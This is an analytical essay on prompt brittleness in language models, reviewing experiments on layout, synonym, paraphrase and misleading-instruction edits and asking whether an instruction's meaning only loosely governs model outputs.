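# Does prompt brittleness show that an instruction's meaning only loosely governs what a language model computes?

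## What prompt brittleness is, and what it could show

Prompt brittleness, which many researchers call prompt sensitivity, is a change in a language model's answers or accuracy caused by changing the prompt without changing the request. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next, and a prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it to work from. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found, in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (large language models), that accuracy on one antonym task differed by a factor of four between prompts that all asked for the opposites of the same words.

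Prompt brittleness matters outside the laboratory because people direct language models mostly in writing. Developers put standing instructions in the prompt, and some write specifications, documents describing how a model should behave, for use in training, in the prompt or in both. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change the model's answer. The instruction's meaning may only loosely govern what the model computes, but brittleness alone does not show this.

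The surface form of a prompt is its wording, order, punctuation and layout, as distinct from what it asks. An edit to the surface form is meaning-preserving if a competent reader would say that it leaves the request unchanged. Such edits vary widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) separates research on formatting, such as letter case and spacing, from research on paraphrase, and *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) points to paraphrases that carry the same message but share no words. Hardly anyone thinks that an extra space changes a question, but paraphrases need checking. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people judge whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". Without such a check, an experimenter may record brittleness where the model correctly answered a slightly different question.

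### From a prompt to an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a language model as a mathematical function, which is the easiest way to follow how a prompt leads to an answer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that two nearly identical strings can become different token sequences, and the difference then carries through the rest of the computation.

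The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation known as attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the positions to its left, and never from those to its right. By the top of the stack, the vector at the last position can therefore draw on the whole prompt. An output layer turns this one vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token y with logit z_y is then

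P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks the likeliest token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the chain again.

Suppose that after "The antonym of push is" the token "pull" has a logit of 9.0 and "shove" has 8.5. The gap between the leading answer and the runner-up is the decision margin, here 0.5, which makes "pull" about 1.6 times as likely as "shove". Rewording the prompt changes the vectors along the chain, so both logits move. If "shove" gains more than 0.5 on "pull", the answer flips, meaning that the chosen answer to that item (one question in a test) changes. With a margin of 5, the same edit would have left the answer unchanged.

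No step in this chain is there to extract a prompt's meaning and discard its wording. "The antonym of push is" and "What word is the opposite of push?" enter as different tokens, in different numbers, at different positions. When they lead to the same answer, it is because training has shaped the layers to bring the two inputs close enough together by the end. Liu and Chu measure the difference in the log probability of a given next token under two prompts with the same meaning. There is no reason to expect that difference to be exactly zero for two different inputs, so only a difference large enough to change answers needs explaining.

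Training a model to follow instructions should reduce its brittleness. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it would complete the sentence "The antonym of push is", but it might just as plausibly follow a question about antonyms with another question, as on a worksheet, as with an answer. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to carry out written requests, across many tasks and phrasings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, find reports of high brittleness counterintuitive for this reason.

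### Loose coupling, strong and weak

Loose coupling is the claim that an instruction's meaning only partly determines what the model computes. In the strong form, the model does not use the meaning at all. Given "push", it would produce "pull" because the two words often appear together in ordinary text, whether or not the prompt asked for an antonym. In the weak form, the model does use the meaning, but how much the meaning affects the output depends on the wording.

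"Using the meaning" here requires only that the model's computation differ between requests for an opposite and requests for a similar word, across the many ways of wording each. It does not require consciousness, or understanding in whatever sense philosophers would accept. One sign that a model uses the meaning would be a task representation, a pattern of internal activity that encodes which task the model is to perform.

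The strong form is bold and easy to refute. Solid evidence that changes in an instruction's meaning produce corresponding changes in the model's answers, across a wide range of wordings, would refute it. The weak form is hard to refute because two different inputs almost never yield identical probabilities, so some version of it is almost certainly true. It is interesting only if it specifies how much meaning's influence on the model varies and whether that variation is enough to change what the model does.

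### Two tests, and how a model can pass one and fail the other

The invariance test keeps the meaning, changes the form, and checks whether behaviour stays the same. The responsiveness test changes the meaning, keeps the form as close as possible, and checks whether behaviour changes to match. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presented the CheckList method for testing language software, adapted both from software engineering and called them invariance tests and directional expectation tests. Both tests compare two outputs without checking either against an answer key, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains. This makes them easy to run, but it also means that a model can pass the invariance test by making the same mistake both times.

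The table gives four imaginary models' answers to three prompts adapted from those of Yang, Li and colleagues. "The antonym of push is" and "What word is the opposite of push?" are the same request in different words. "The synonym of push is" differs from the first by one word but is a contrary request.

| What the imaginary model does | "The antonym of push is" | "What word is the opposite of push?" | "The synonym of push is" | Invariance | Responsiveness |
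|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the request in any wording | pull | pull | shove | pass | pass |
| Names the usual companion of "push" | pull | pull | pull | pass | fail |
| Carries out the request only when it is a sentence to finish | pull | door | shove | fail | pass |
| Free-associates from the wording | pull | door | pull | fail | fail |

The model that always answers with the word usually paired with "push" gives the same answer under every paraphrase, but it makes no use of the instruction. A researcher who tried only paraphrases would call it robust. The model that works only when the prompt is a sentence to finish looks brittle, and it would rank below the first model if the measure were how often answers change between paraphrases. Yet its answer depends on whether the instruction says "antonym" or "synonym".

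Prompt brittleness means that a model's output changes when the prompt's wording or format changes but the instruction's meaning stays the same. This shows that something besides the meaning helps determine the output, but it leaves open whether the meaning does too.

Researchers on image recognition drew the same distinction before prompts were studied. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described networks that were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that mattered. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that correcting excess sensitivity can make excess invariance worse. They attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. Two pictures a few pixels apart may show different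 digits, while two pictures far apart may show the same one, so a classifier trained to ignore every change below a certain size will either still react to changes that don't matter or start to miss changes that do. The mismatch is extreme in prompts, since one word can reverse a request and a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. A developer who trained a model only for stable answers might get them by making the model less responsive to the instruction.

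Passing the responsiveness test isn't conclusive either. Meaning never changes without some change in the text, so a model might be responding to the word "antonym" without representing the idea of an opposite. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test in many wordings, including some that avoid the word, or by looking inside the model. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to look inside. They object that comparing final outputs is too coarse, because the way a model combines the words of its input can change while the answer stays the same.

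### Five explanations for a flip

When a reworded prompt changes the recorded answer, the explanation closest to loose coupling is that the model responds to the prompt's surface form. Certain layouts and phrases appeared with certain kinds of text in training, and those associations still influence the output. If this is what happens, rewording should sometimes change the answer even on easy items, and the harmful edits should be those that make a prompt look unfamiliar, whether or not they carry any information. Making the instruction clearer should have little effect, because the clearer version is just another wording.

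The prompt may instead have been underspecified, leaving open which task the writer meant or which answers count. "What is the opposite of light?" has two good answers, "dark" and "heavy", so it would be unsurprising if a small edit switched a model from one to the other. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) criticize many studies of brittleness for using underspecified prompts, such as a film review with no instruction to judge its sentiment and no list of labels. The model may just continue describing the film. A researcher who then compares its scores for "positive" and "negative" is comparing two tiny probabilities, and which is larger is close to random. If this explanation is right, the fix is to state the task and the permitted labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*,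 extend the idea to requirements that a prompt leaves unstated, which a model may happen to satisfy by default under one wording and miss under another.

Whether a decision is close depends more on the item than on the instruction. The opposite of "happy" could be "sad" or "unhappy", and if their scores are nearly tied, almost any edit to the prompt will reverse their order. If close decisions cause the flips, the flips should occur mostly on items with a small decision margin and have no consistent direction.

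People may also answer differently when a question's order or emphasis changes, and a model trained on human writing could have picked up the same tendency. If so, its answers should shift on the items where people waver, and in the direction the wording suggests. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between undirected variation and movement toward whatever the prompt emphasizes. If a prompt emphasizes contradiction and the model then labels more pairs of sentences as contradictory, the prompt's content explains the change. Adding extra spaces to a prompt should not cause this kind of directed shift.

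Finally, the substance of the model's answer may not have changed. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported brittleness to faulty scoring. A program that accepts only the exact string "pull" will reject "to pull" or "you would pull it", and rewording a prompt can easily produce such a reply. Another common method compares the probabilities of the listed options without generating a reply, so it can record an answer that the model would not have written.

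| Explanation | Which items flip | Which edits matter | Do clearer instructions help? | What researchers should find inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to surface form | All kinds, easy ones included | Unfamiliar wording or layout, even without information in it | Little | Weak form: a shared task representation whose strength varies with the wording. Strong form: none |
| Underspecified tasks | Items with several fair readings or answer formats | Edits that add or remove information about the task or the permitted answers | A great deal | Competing task representations, or useful information in the middle layers with low scores for every permitted answer |
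| Close decisions | Items with a small decision margin | Almost any edit, in no steady direction | Only where they widen the margin | Small movements of the logits around a near tie |
| Human-like context effects | Items on which people shift too | Order, emphasis and framing; hardly ever spacing | About as much as they help people | More weight on the parts of the input that the wording stresses |
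| Faulty scoring | Items with a right answer in an unexpected form | Edits that alter the format of the reply | Yes, if they fix the format; a better scorer helps as much | No change in the substance of the answer |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and a single flip may need several of them. When a prompt gives a model a film review but no list of labels, both labels get low scores, and the margin between them may be thin enough for a stray line break to reverse their order. An edit flips the answer when the shift it causes is bigger than the margin, so a thin margin explains a flip only in combination with something that explains the shift, such as the model's attention to surface form.

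The possible explanations for a flip differ in how much of the loose-coupling claim they allow. If the scorer was at fault, there is no change of answer to explain. If the prompt was underspecified, the instruction had no single meaning. Close decisions are compatible with a mild version of the weak form, in which the meaning narrows the answer to two or three candidates and the surface form determines which one the model gives. If people's answers shift in the same way under the same rewordings, then either human answers are also loosely coupled to meaning or the edits did not quite preserve the meaning. Flips would point clearly to surface form if they persisted with a fair scorer and a full instruction, on items with a wide margin where people's answers stay the same. Even those flips would support only the weak form, unless the model also failed the responsiveness test.

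## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

### Layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of prompts the same and varied only the layout: capital letters, spaces, line breaks, the punctuation after a label, and the numbering of options. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 percentage points between two layouts. Much of the current research on brittleness builds on this experiment.

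A small handwritten grammar defines which layouts are equivalent. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels, even if their capitals and punctuation differ. "Passage: ... Answer: ..." is equivalent to "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...", but not to "Text: ... Reply: ...". This rule is strict enough that it is hard to argue that switching between equivalent layouts changes the request.

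Sclar et al. (2023) tested ten randomly chosen prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Every prompt contained an instruction and one or five worked examples, and the examples and their order stayed the same across layouts. The spread, meaning the best layout's accuracy minus the worst's, had a median of 7.5 points. In a wider search over 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, with maximums of 87.6 and 56.2. The spread can only grow as more layouts are tried, so the medians are a better guide to an ordinary task than the often-quoted maximum of 76 points.

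Some single edits had large effects. When the task was to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Picking labels at random would give 25%, so the colons must have consistently pushed the model's ranking towards wrong labels rather than merely making its choices random.

How well a layout worked for one model was a poor guide to how well it worked for another. When Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, changing the layout reversed which model scored higher about 14% of the time, with a lead of at least two points each way. The weak correlation between models counts against the idea that a layout does harm because it is rare in ordinary text, since models trained on similar text should then do badly with the same layouts. It suggests instead that each model picked up its own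 quirks in training.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Changing words is more likely to alter a prompt's meaning than changing spaces, because few pairs of words mean exactly the same thing. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reports tests of 23 models, with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on reworded versions of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. SQuAD has questions whose answers are phrases from a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has open-ended questions about clinical cases, and a language model scores the answers against medical guidelines, with a maximum of 50 points.

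The researchers made two new versions of the test items. For the first, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms, with instructions to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. For the second, a parser identified the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, and the same model then made a grammatical change that the parse allowed, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. To preserve meaning, the researchers relied on the instructions to the model, a required list of its substitutions, and rules about when each grammatical change could apply. The paper reports no check by human readers.

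Substituting synonyms lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, and changing the grammar lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, scored by how many words an answer shares with the correct one, the losses were 3.38 and 2.72 points. On AMEGA, they were 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50. The researchers infer that models rely more on "surface-level lexical patterns than on abstract linguistic competence".

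Their example gives a reason for doubt. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The edit therefore replaced the name of Maslow's theory with a phrase that isn't the name of anything. A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but the question is harder because the edit removed information that a competent reader would use.

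The pattern of losses suggests that such damage was common. Eleven of the models scored above 75% on the original MMLU questions. They come from five companies and differ greatly in size, yet each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. If different models did better with different wordings, the losses should vary more, as they did with the layouts of Sclar and colleagues. A fixed set of spoiled questions would lower every competent model's score by about the same amount. Memory of the published questions could also produce even losses if all the models had been trained on the same text, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

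Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than smaller ones (the correlation was 0.84). This does not necessarily show that scale makes brittleness worse, because the weakest models had hardly any accuracy to lose. The smallest scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than grammatical changes did. The gap was wide on MMLU, where the synonym version also reworded the answer options. The synonym edits also covered more text, because they applied to the entire item, while the grammatical edits changed only main clauses.

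Even with perfect synonyms, the experiment would not support the inference about linguistic competence. Making a sentence passive keeps every content word and preserves who did what to whom, so a reader who cared only about meaning would be affected less by that change than by a slightly wrong synonym. Showing that a model neglects sentence structure would require pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words but differ in meaning because of their structure. Llama-3.3-70B also still answered about 71% of the synonym version of MMLU correctly, and remembered word patterns are a poor explanation for that, since the edits had broken many of them. The experiment does support the narrower claim that word choice affects benchmark scores more than sentence structure does, at least for edits of this kind.

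Researchers also differ in what they count as the same request. For *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. They describe the variants as semantically equivalent, but some contain irrelevant history or fiction, and others add hedges such as "roughly", which can change the request. They found that instructions with domain-specific terms tended to get steadier results. This fits the Maslow example, since a technical term has a more precise meaning than its everyday synonyms.

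### A more careful check of meaning

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) put more work into checking their edits in *Brittlebench*. They count an edit as meaning-preserving if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They thought four kinds of edit were most likely to break this rule: adding typos, deleting small words such as "of", joining words together and splitting them apart. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with such edits and flagged five as having lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. About 98% of the experts' ratings of paraphrases written by GPT-4o were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

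The researchers then ran two commercial models and six open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For six of the eight models, the table gives average accuracy on the original questions, followed by the points lost to the most harmful edit of each kind. Padding means five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Added text means a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.

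| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Typos, spacing and deleted words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

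The paraphrase column bears most directly on whether meaning governs the answer, and the losses there are small for every model except GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. Here it lost 0.8 points, averaged over MMLU and five other benchmarks, when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary of the questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but poor synonyms in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* would produce this sort of gap. However, Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by putting it into more standard language, so the small losses may understate the effect of rewording.

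GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under edits as different as spaces around punctuation, a persona and a paraphrase, but almost nothing under padding. With minimal reasoning, it also scored below Qwen 3 32B on the original questions, which is odd for a much stronger model. The way the researchers ran it may have contributed to these results, and the losses are so similar across such different edits that they are hard to attribute to any particular wording.

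Typos hurt every model, but by default each word had a 50% chance of getting one. The judges confirmed that the questions could still be answered, though the edits may have made them harder to read. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss under three of these word-level edits, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Adding quotation marks around the text caused the largest loss in the table, lowering the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the score was 10.7%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain them. The most likely explanation is that many replies contained no answer the grading program could find, because it accepted only a letter inside a special tag.

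Tests of code writing had a similar problem. When the prompt contained split words, models copied the broken spacing into their programs, which then would not run. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Copying the spacing is a real failure in code, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood what program to write.

### The scoring objection

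Hua and colleagues claim that faulty scoring causes much of the reported brittleness. To test this, they ran four small open models and three commercial ones, all instruction-tuned, on six benchmarks. They used 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in the wording of the instruction, in whether letters or numbers labelled the options, and in the form of reply they requested. The researchers scored the models once with conventional fixed rules and once with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer.

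For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule compares the probabilities of the listed options and does not use the model's written reply. One template includes the instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to "I" as the first word, so a scorer that compares "A", "B", "C" and "D" at that point is comparing four unlikely tokens. The rule for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

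Changing the scorer greatly reduced the variation between templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under the fixed rule, Gemma-2, an open Google model, scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, it averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

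The paper also gives the range of Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge as 0.17, which is inconsistent with the reported standard deviation of about 0.005. If the highest and lowest of 12 values are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least 0.17/√24, or about 0.035, and it is that low only when the other ten values lie exactly halfway between them. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also produced a deviation of about 0.005, so the deviation is the figure to trust. A range of 0.017 would fit it, which suggests a slipped decimal point. The paper is also inconsistent about NarrativeQA, where the ranking correlation under fixed scoring is 0.40 in the text and 0.59 in the table. Under the judge, the correlation is 0.87, higher than either figure.

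Human marking suggests that the judge was not simply lenient. Three students marked 600 answers from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, except on NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate. A fair scorer also doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the fixed scorer could recognize equivalent formulas, and results were about as stable with it as with the judge.

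Sclar and colleagues scored their models either by comparing the probabilities of the options or by checking whether a reply began with the right string, and the objection applies to both methods. The choice of method also affected their results. A single layout edit moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time under string matching, but only 11% under probability ranking. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the same family as models Sclar and colleagues used, and its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018 under the judge. The older results are therefore unlikely to merely reflect worse models. However, the prompts in the 2023 experiment contained worked examples showing what an answer should look like. These should have reduced the trouble with reply formats, so the objection may explain less of that experiment than of others.

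This objection applies less to *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. The original and reworded questions called for the same form of answer, so a rigid scorer should have made similar mistakes on both. The size of the effect still depends on the scorer, however. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered SQuAD scores by about 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 when answers got credit for sharing words with the correct one, and 1.8 when the researchers measured similarity of meaning. These scales aren't equivalent, but the drop is smaller with less rigid scoring, as Hua and colleagues would predict.

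Better scoring also left some instability in the paper's own results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the ranking correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's higher figure for the same benchmark, 0.90, includes the three commercial models, and a ranking is easier to preserve when the models differ widely in ability.

### Steady averages, changing answers

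A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. Suppose that a model answers ten questions under two wordings of the same instruction:

| Wording | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–8 | Questions 9–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| B | wrong | right | right | 80% |

Rewording the instruction changed the outcome on four questions out of ten. As many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is zero and the averages alone would make the model look perfectly robust.

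The human raters in the study by Hua and colleagues looked at individual questions, and they found flips of this kind. Correctness was identical under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall and for 52% on GPQA Diamond. On ARC-Challenge it was identical for 86%. The model there was Gemma-2, whose average accuracy had hardly moved, and it still went from right to wrong or back on 7 of the 50 questions in the sample. Rigid scoring can't explain these flips, because people read the replies. (The figure for MATH, 68%, is less informative, since those templates also used different worked examples.)

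Counting a question as changed when even one template changes its answer makes flips look more common than they are. If a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time, independently under each template, there is a 46% chance of at least one change over 12 templates. The 48% of GPQA questions that changed could therefore include many with a single error as well as many that the model answered at random.

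Romanou and colleagues offer a measure that avoids this problem. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions arises because some are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. Variance within a question arises when rewording it changes whether the model answers correctly. In the example with ten questions, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance within a question is 0 for six of them and 0.25 for the other four, which the model answers correctly half the time, so the average is 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 62.5% of the total variance, even though average accuracy did not change.

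By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A large share can come from just a few questions. For example, if a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right under every wording, and the other ten right half the time, its accuracy is 95% and wording accounts for 53% of the variance. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the model's replies counts as an effect of wording. But the measure misses every case in which an edit changes one wrong answer into another.

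The share of variance due to wording can also be calculated from the human ratings. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, treating the 12 templates as the raters. For right-or-wrong scores, the share is 11/12 × (1 − kappa). This gives about 21% for ARC-Challenge, 30% for GPQA Diamond, and between 19% and 25% for the other four benchmarks. Each sample has only 50 questions, and the edits are ordinary paraphrases, which are gentler than typos and padding. Even so, the share is well above zero with human marking. The scoring objection explains most of the large swings in average accuracy, but the answers themselves are still moderately unstable.

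### What a failed invariance test can establish

If a faithful paraphrase changes a model's answer, and the scorer is fair and the model's output isn't random, then the meaning of the request did not determine the answer by itself. With enough such cases, researchers can estimate how often this happens and which edits cause it. These cases also show that accuracy measured with one wording may not carry over to another, which is reason enough to test several.

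However, an invariance test doesn't show why a change in wording flips the model's answer. It also doesn't show how much the instruction's meaning contributes, because the test never varies that meaning. Distinguishing a near tie between answers from sensitivity to certain phrases requires looking at decision margins.

Most of these experiments hardly changed the instruction. Sclar and colleagues rearranged the layout around an instruction that stayed essentially the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reworded the test questions, and so did *Brittlebench* in its paraphrases. Hua and colleagues did systematically reword the instruction itself, and their models' average accuracy barely changed under a fair scorer. So the largest published effects are not evidence that rewording an instruction makes a model do a different task.

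That steadiness doesn't show that the models were using the instruction, either. When a science question is followed by four options, the task is clear even without the line "Select the correct answer" above it. A model could get the same score under all 12 templates without using that line. Exam questions are also an easier test of instruction-following than, say, a length limit. To find out whether a model is using an instruction, researchers have to change what the instruction requires.

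## Experiments that change or remove the meaning

If the strong form of loose coupling is right, changing an instruction's meaning should have no systematic effect on what the model does. Researchers have tested this by removing the instruction, replacing it with one for a different task, or reversing its meaning.

If a model keeps doing the original task after its instruction is removed, it may have worked out the task from the rest of the prompt. Continuing the original task despite a clear instruction to do something else is much stronger evidence that an instruction's meaning only loosely governs what the model computes, because the model has failed to do as asked. The best-known experiment mixed these two cases.

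### Instructions for the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not entail the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", so the right answer is "no". Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates by hand, each with slots for the two texts.

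| Kind of template | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis | What it asks, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that [hypothesis]?" | Whether the premise entails the hypothesis |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as [hypothesis]?" | Whether the two texts mean the same |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" | What the premise is about |
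| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long | Nothing |
| Null | No added text | Nothing |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Webson and Pavlick first measured how quickly the models learned, since a model that understands its instruction should need fewer examples. They trained most of the models on up to 256 labelled examples in a given template, put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt, and then tested the models on new pairs.

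The models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Most models did worse with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template, but GPT-3 did about equally well with all of these templates. Nearly every model did worse with no added text at all, so even irrelevant text, such as a remark about fish flakes, helped. Punctuation may be part of the reason, because Webson and Pavlick found that it had a large effect on performance with irrelevant templates.

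However, learning speed is a weak test of whether a model uses its instruction. The labelled examples demonstrate the NLI task, and NLI answers are marked correct whatever the instruction is, so even a model that understood a misleading instruction perfectly would have to learn to disregard it. In a later pilot with eight students, one who was told to judge paraphrases but graded on NLI soon disregarded the instruction and judged whether the second text followed from the first.

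The results without any examples are more informative. Only the T0 models, which were instruction-tuned, scored well above chance. T0++, the version trained on the most tasks, got 78% right when the prompt was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper NLI instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ must instead have been doing something close to NLI.

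Still, T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. So even in 2021, the instruction's meaning had some effect on how well the model with the most instruction training performed, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim.

Webson and Pavlick also changed the words the models had to answer with. When ALBERT had to say "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the normal labels. Arbitrary labels such as "cat" and "dog" slowed learning too. So the ordinary meanings of the answer words influenced the models more than the meaning of the question did. Meaning wasn't the only influence, though, because "agree" and "disagree" worked much worse than "yes" and "no".

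### The same prompts given to people

The 2021 experiment assumed that people would do badly at NLI if their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this with lightly edited versions of 22 of the templates. They analysed answers from 504 online workers, each of whom saw one test item before anything else. For the misleading instructions, they chose pairs of texts for which following the instruction and doing NLI required opposite answers. Unlike in the original experiment, each answer therefore showed which task the person or model had done.

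People still did NLI when the instructions were irrelevant. When a complaint about Middle English inflections stood between the two texts, people gave the right NLI answer 79% of the time, and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. People seem to do NLI by default when they see a passage followed by a claim, so the models' success with irrelevant instructions is no evidence that they read instructions differently from people.

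With misleading instructions, people mostly did the task the instruction described. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models trained heavily on instructions, tended to do NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people but was inconsistent. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, GPT-4 gave the NLI answer for all five pairs, while the people all answered the question they were asked.

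The people did not always follow the instructions either. As a control, each later answered two more questions with misleading instructions, and only 238 of the 504 answered both as instructed. If the two answers were independent, that is a success rate of about 69% per question. Some of the errors were probably due to carelessness, and the paper's claim that people follow misleading instructions "faithfully" is too strong. The contrast with T0++ and Flan-T5 still holds, because people's answers changed with the instruction.

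### How much the input gives away

Bayes' rule gives a simple description of how a model could combine its instruction with what the input suggests about the task:

P(task | input, instruction) ∝ P(task | input) × P(instruction | task, input)

The first factor on the right is how strongly the input alone suggests a task. The second is how likely a writer who wanted that task would be to write that instruction. A remark about bonito flakes has roughly the same low probability whichever task the writer wants, so the second factor has almost no effect and the default task remains the most probable.

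Suppose that a premise and hypothesis make NLI 99 times as likely as a grammar check to be the intended task, and that the prompt asks "Is that grammatically correct?" If a model treats this question as 50 times more likely to come from someone who wants a grammar check than from someone who wants NLI, it will still favour NLI by about two to one. If it treats the question as 10,000 times more likely, it will favour the grammar check by about 100 to one. The second model is the sensible one, since hardly anybody asks about grammar to find out about entailment. T0++ behaved more like the first. Relying on the input was reasonable, but T0++ gave a plain instruction too little weight.

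Even if models don't calculate probabilities of tasks, this account predicts that removing the instruction from a familiar task will do little harm. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with and without a line telling them to pick the correct option and reply with only its label. When the options were labelled with numbers, removing the line lowered accuracy by an average of 1.87 points across 17 models.

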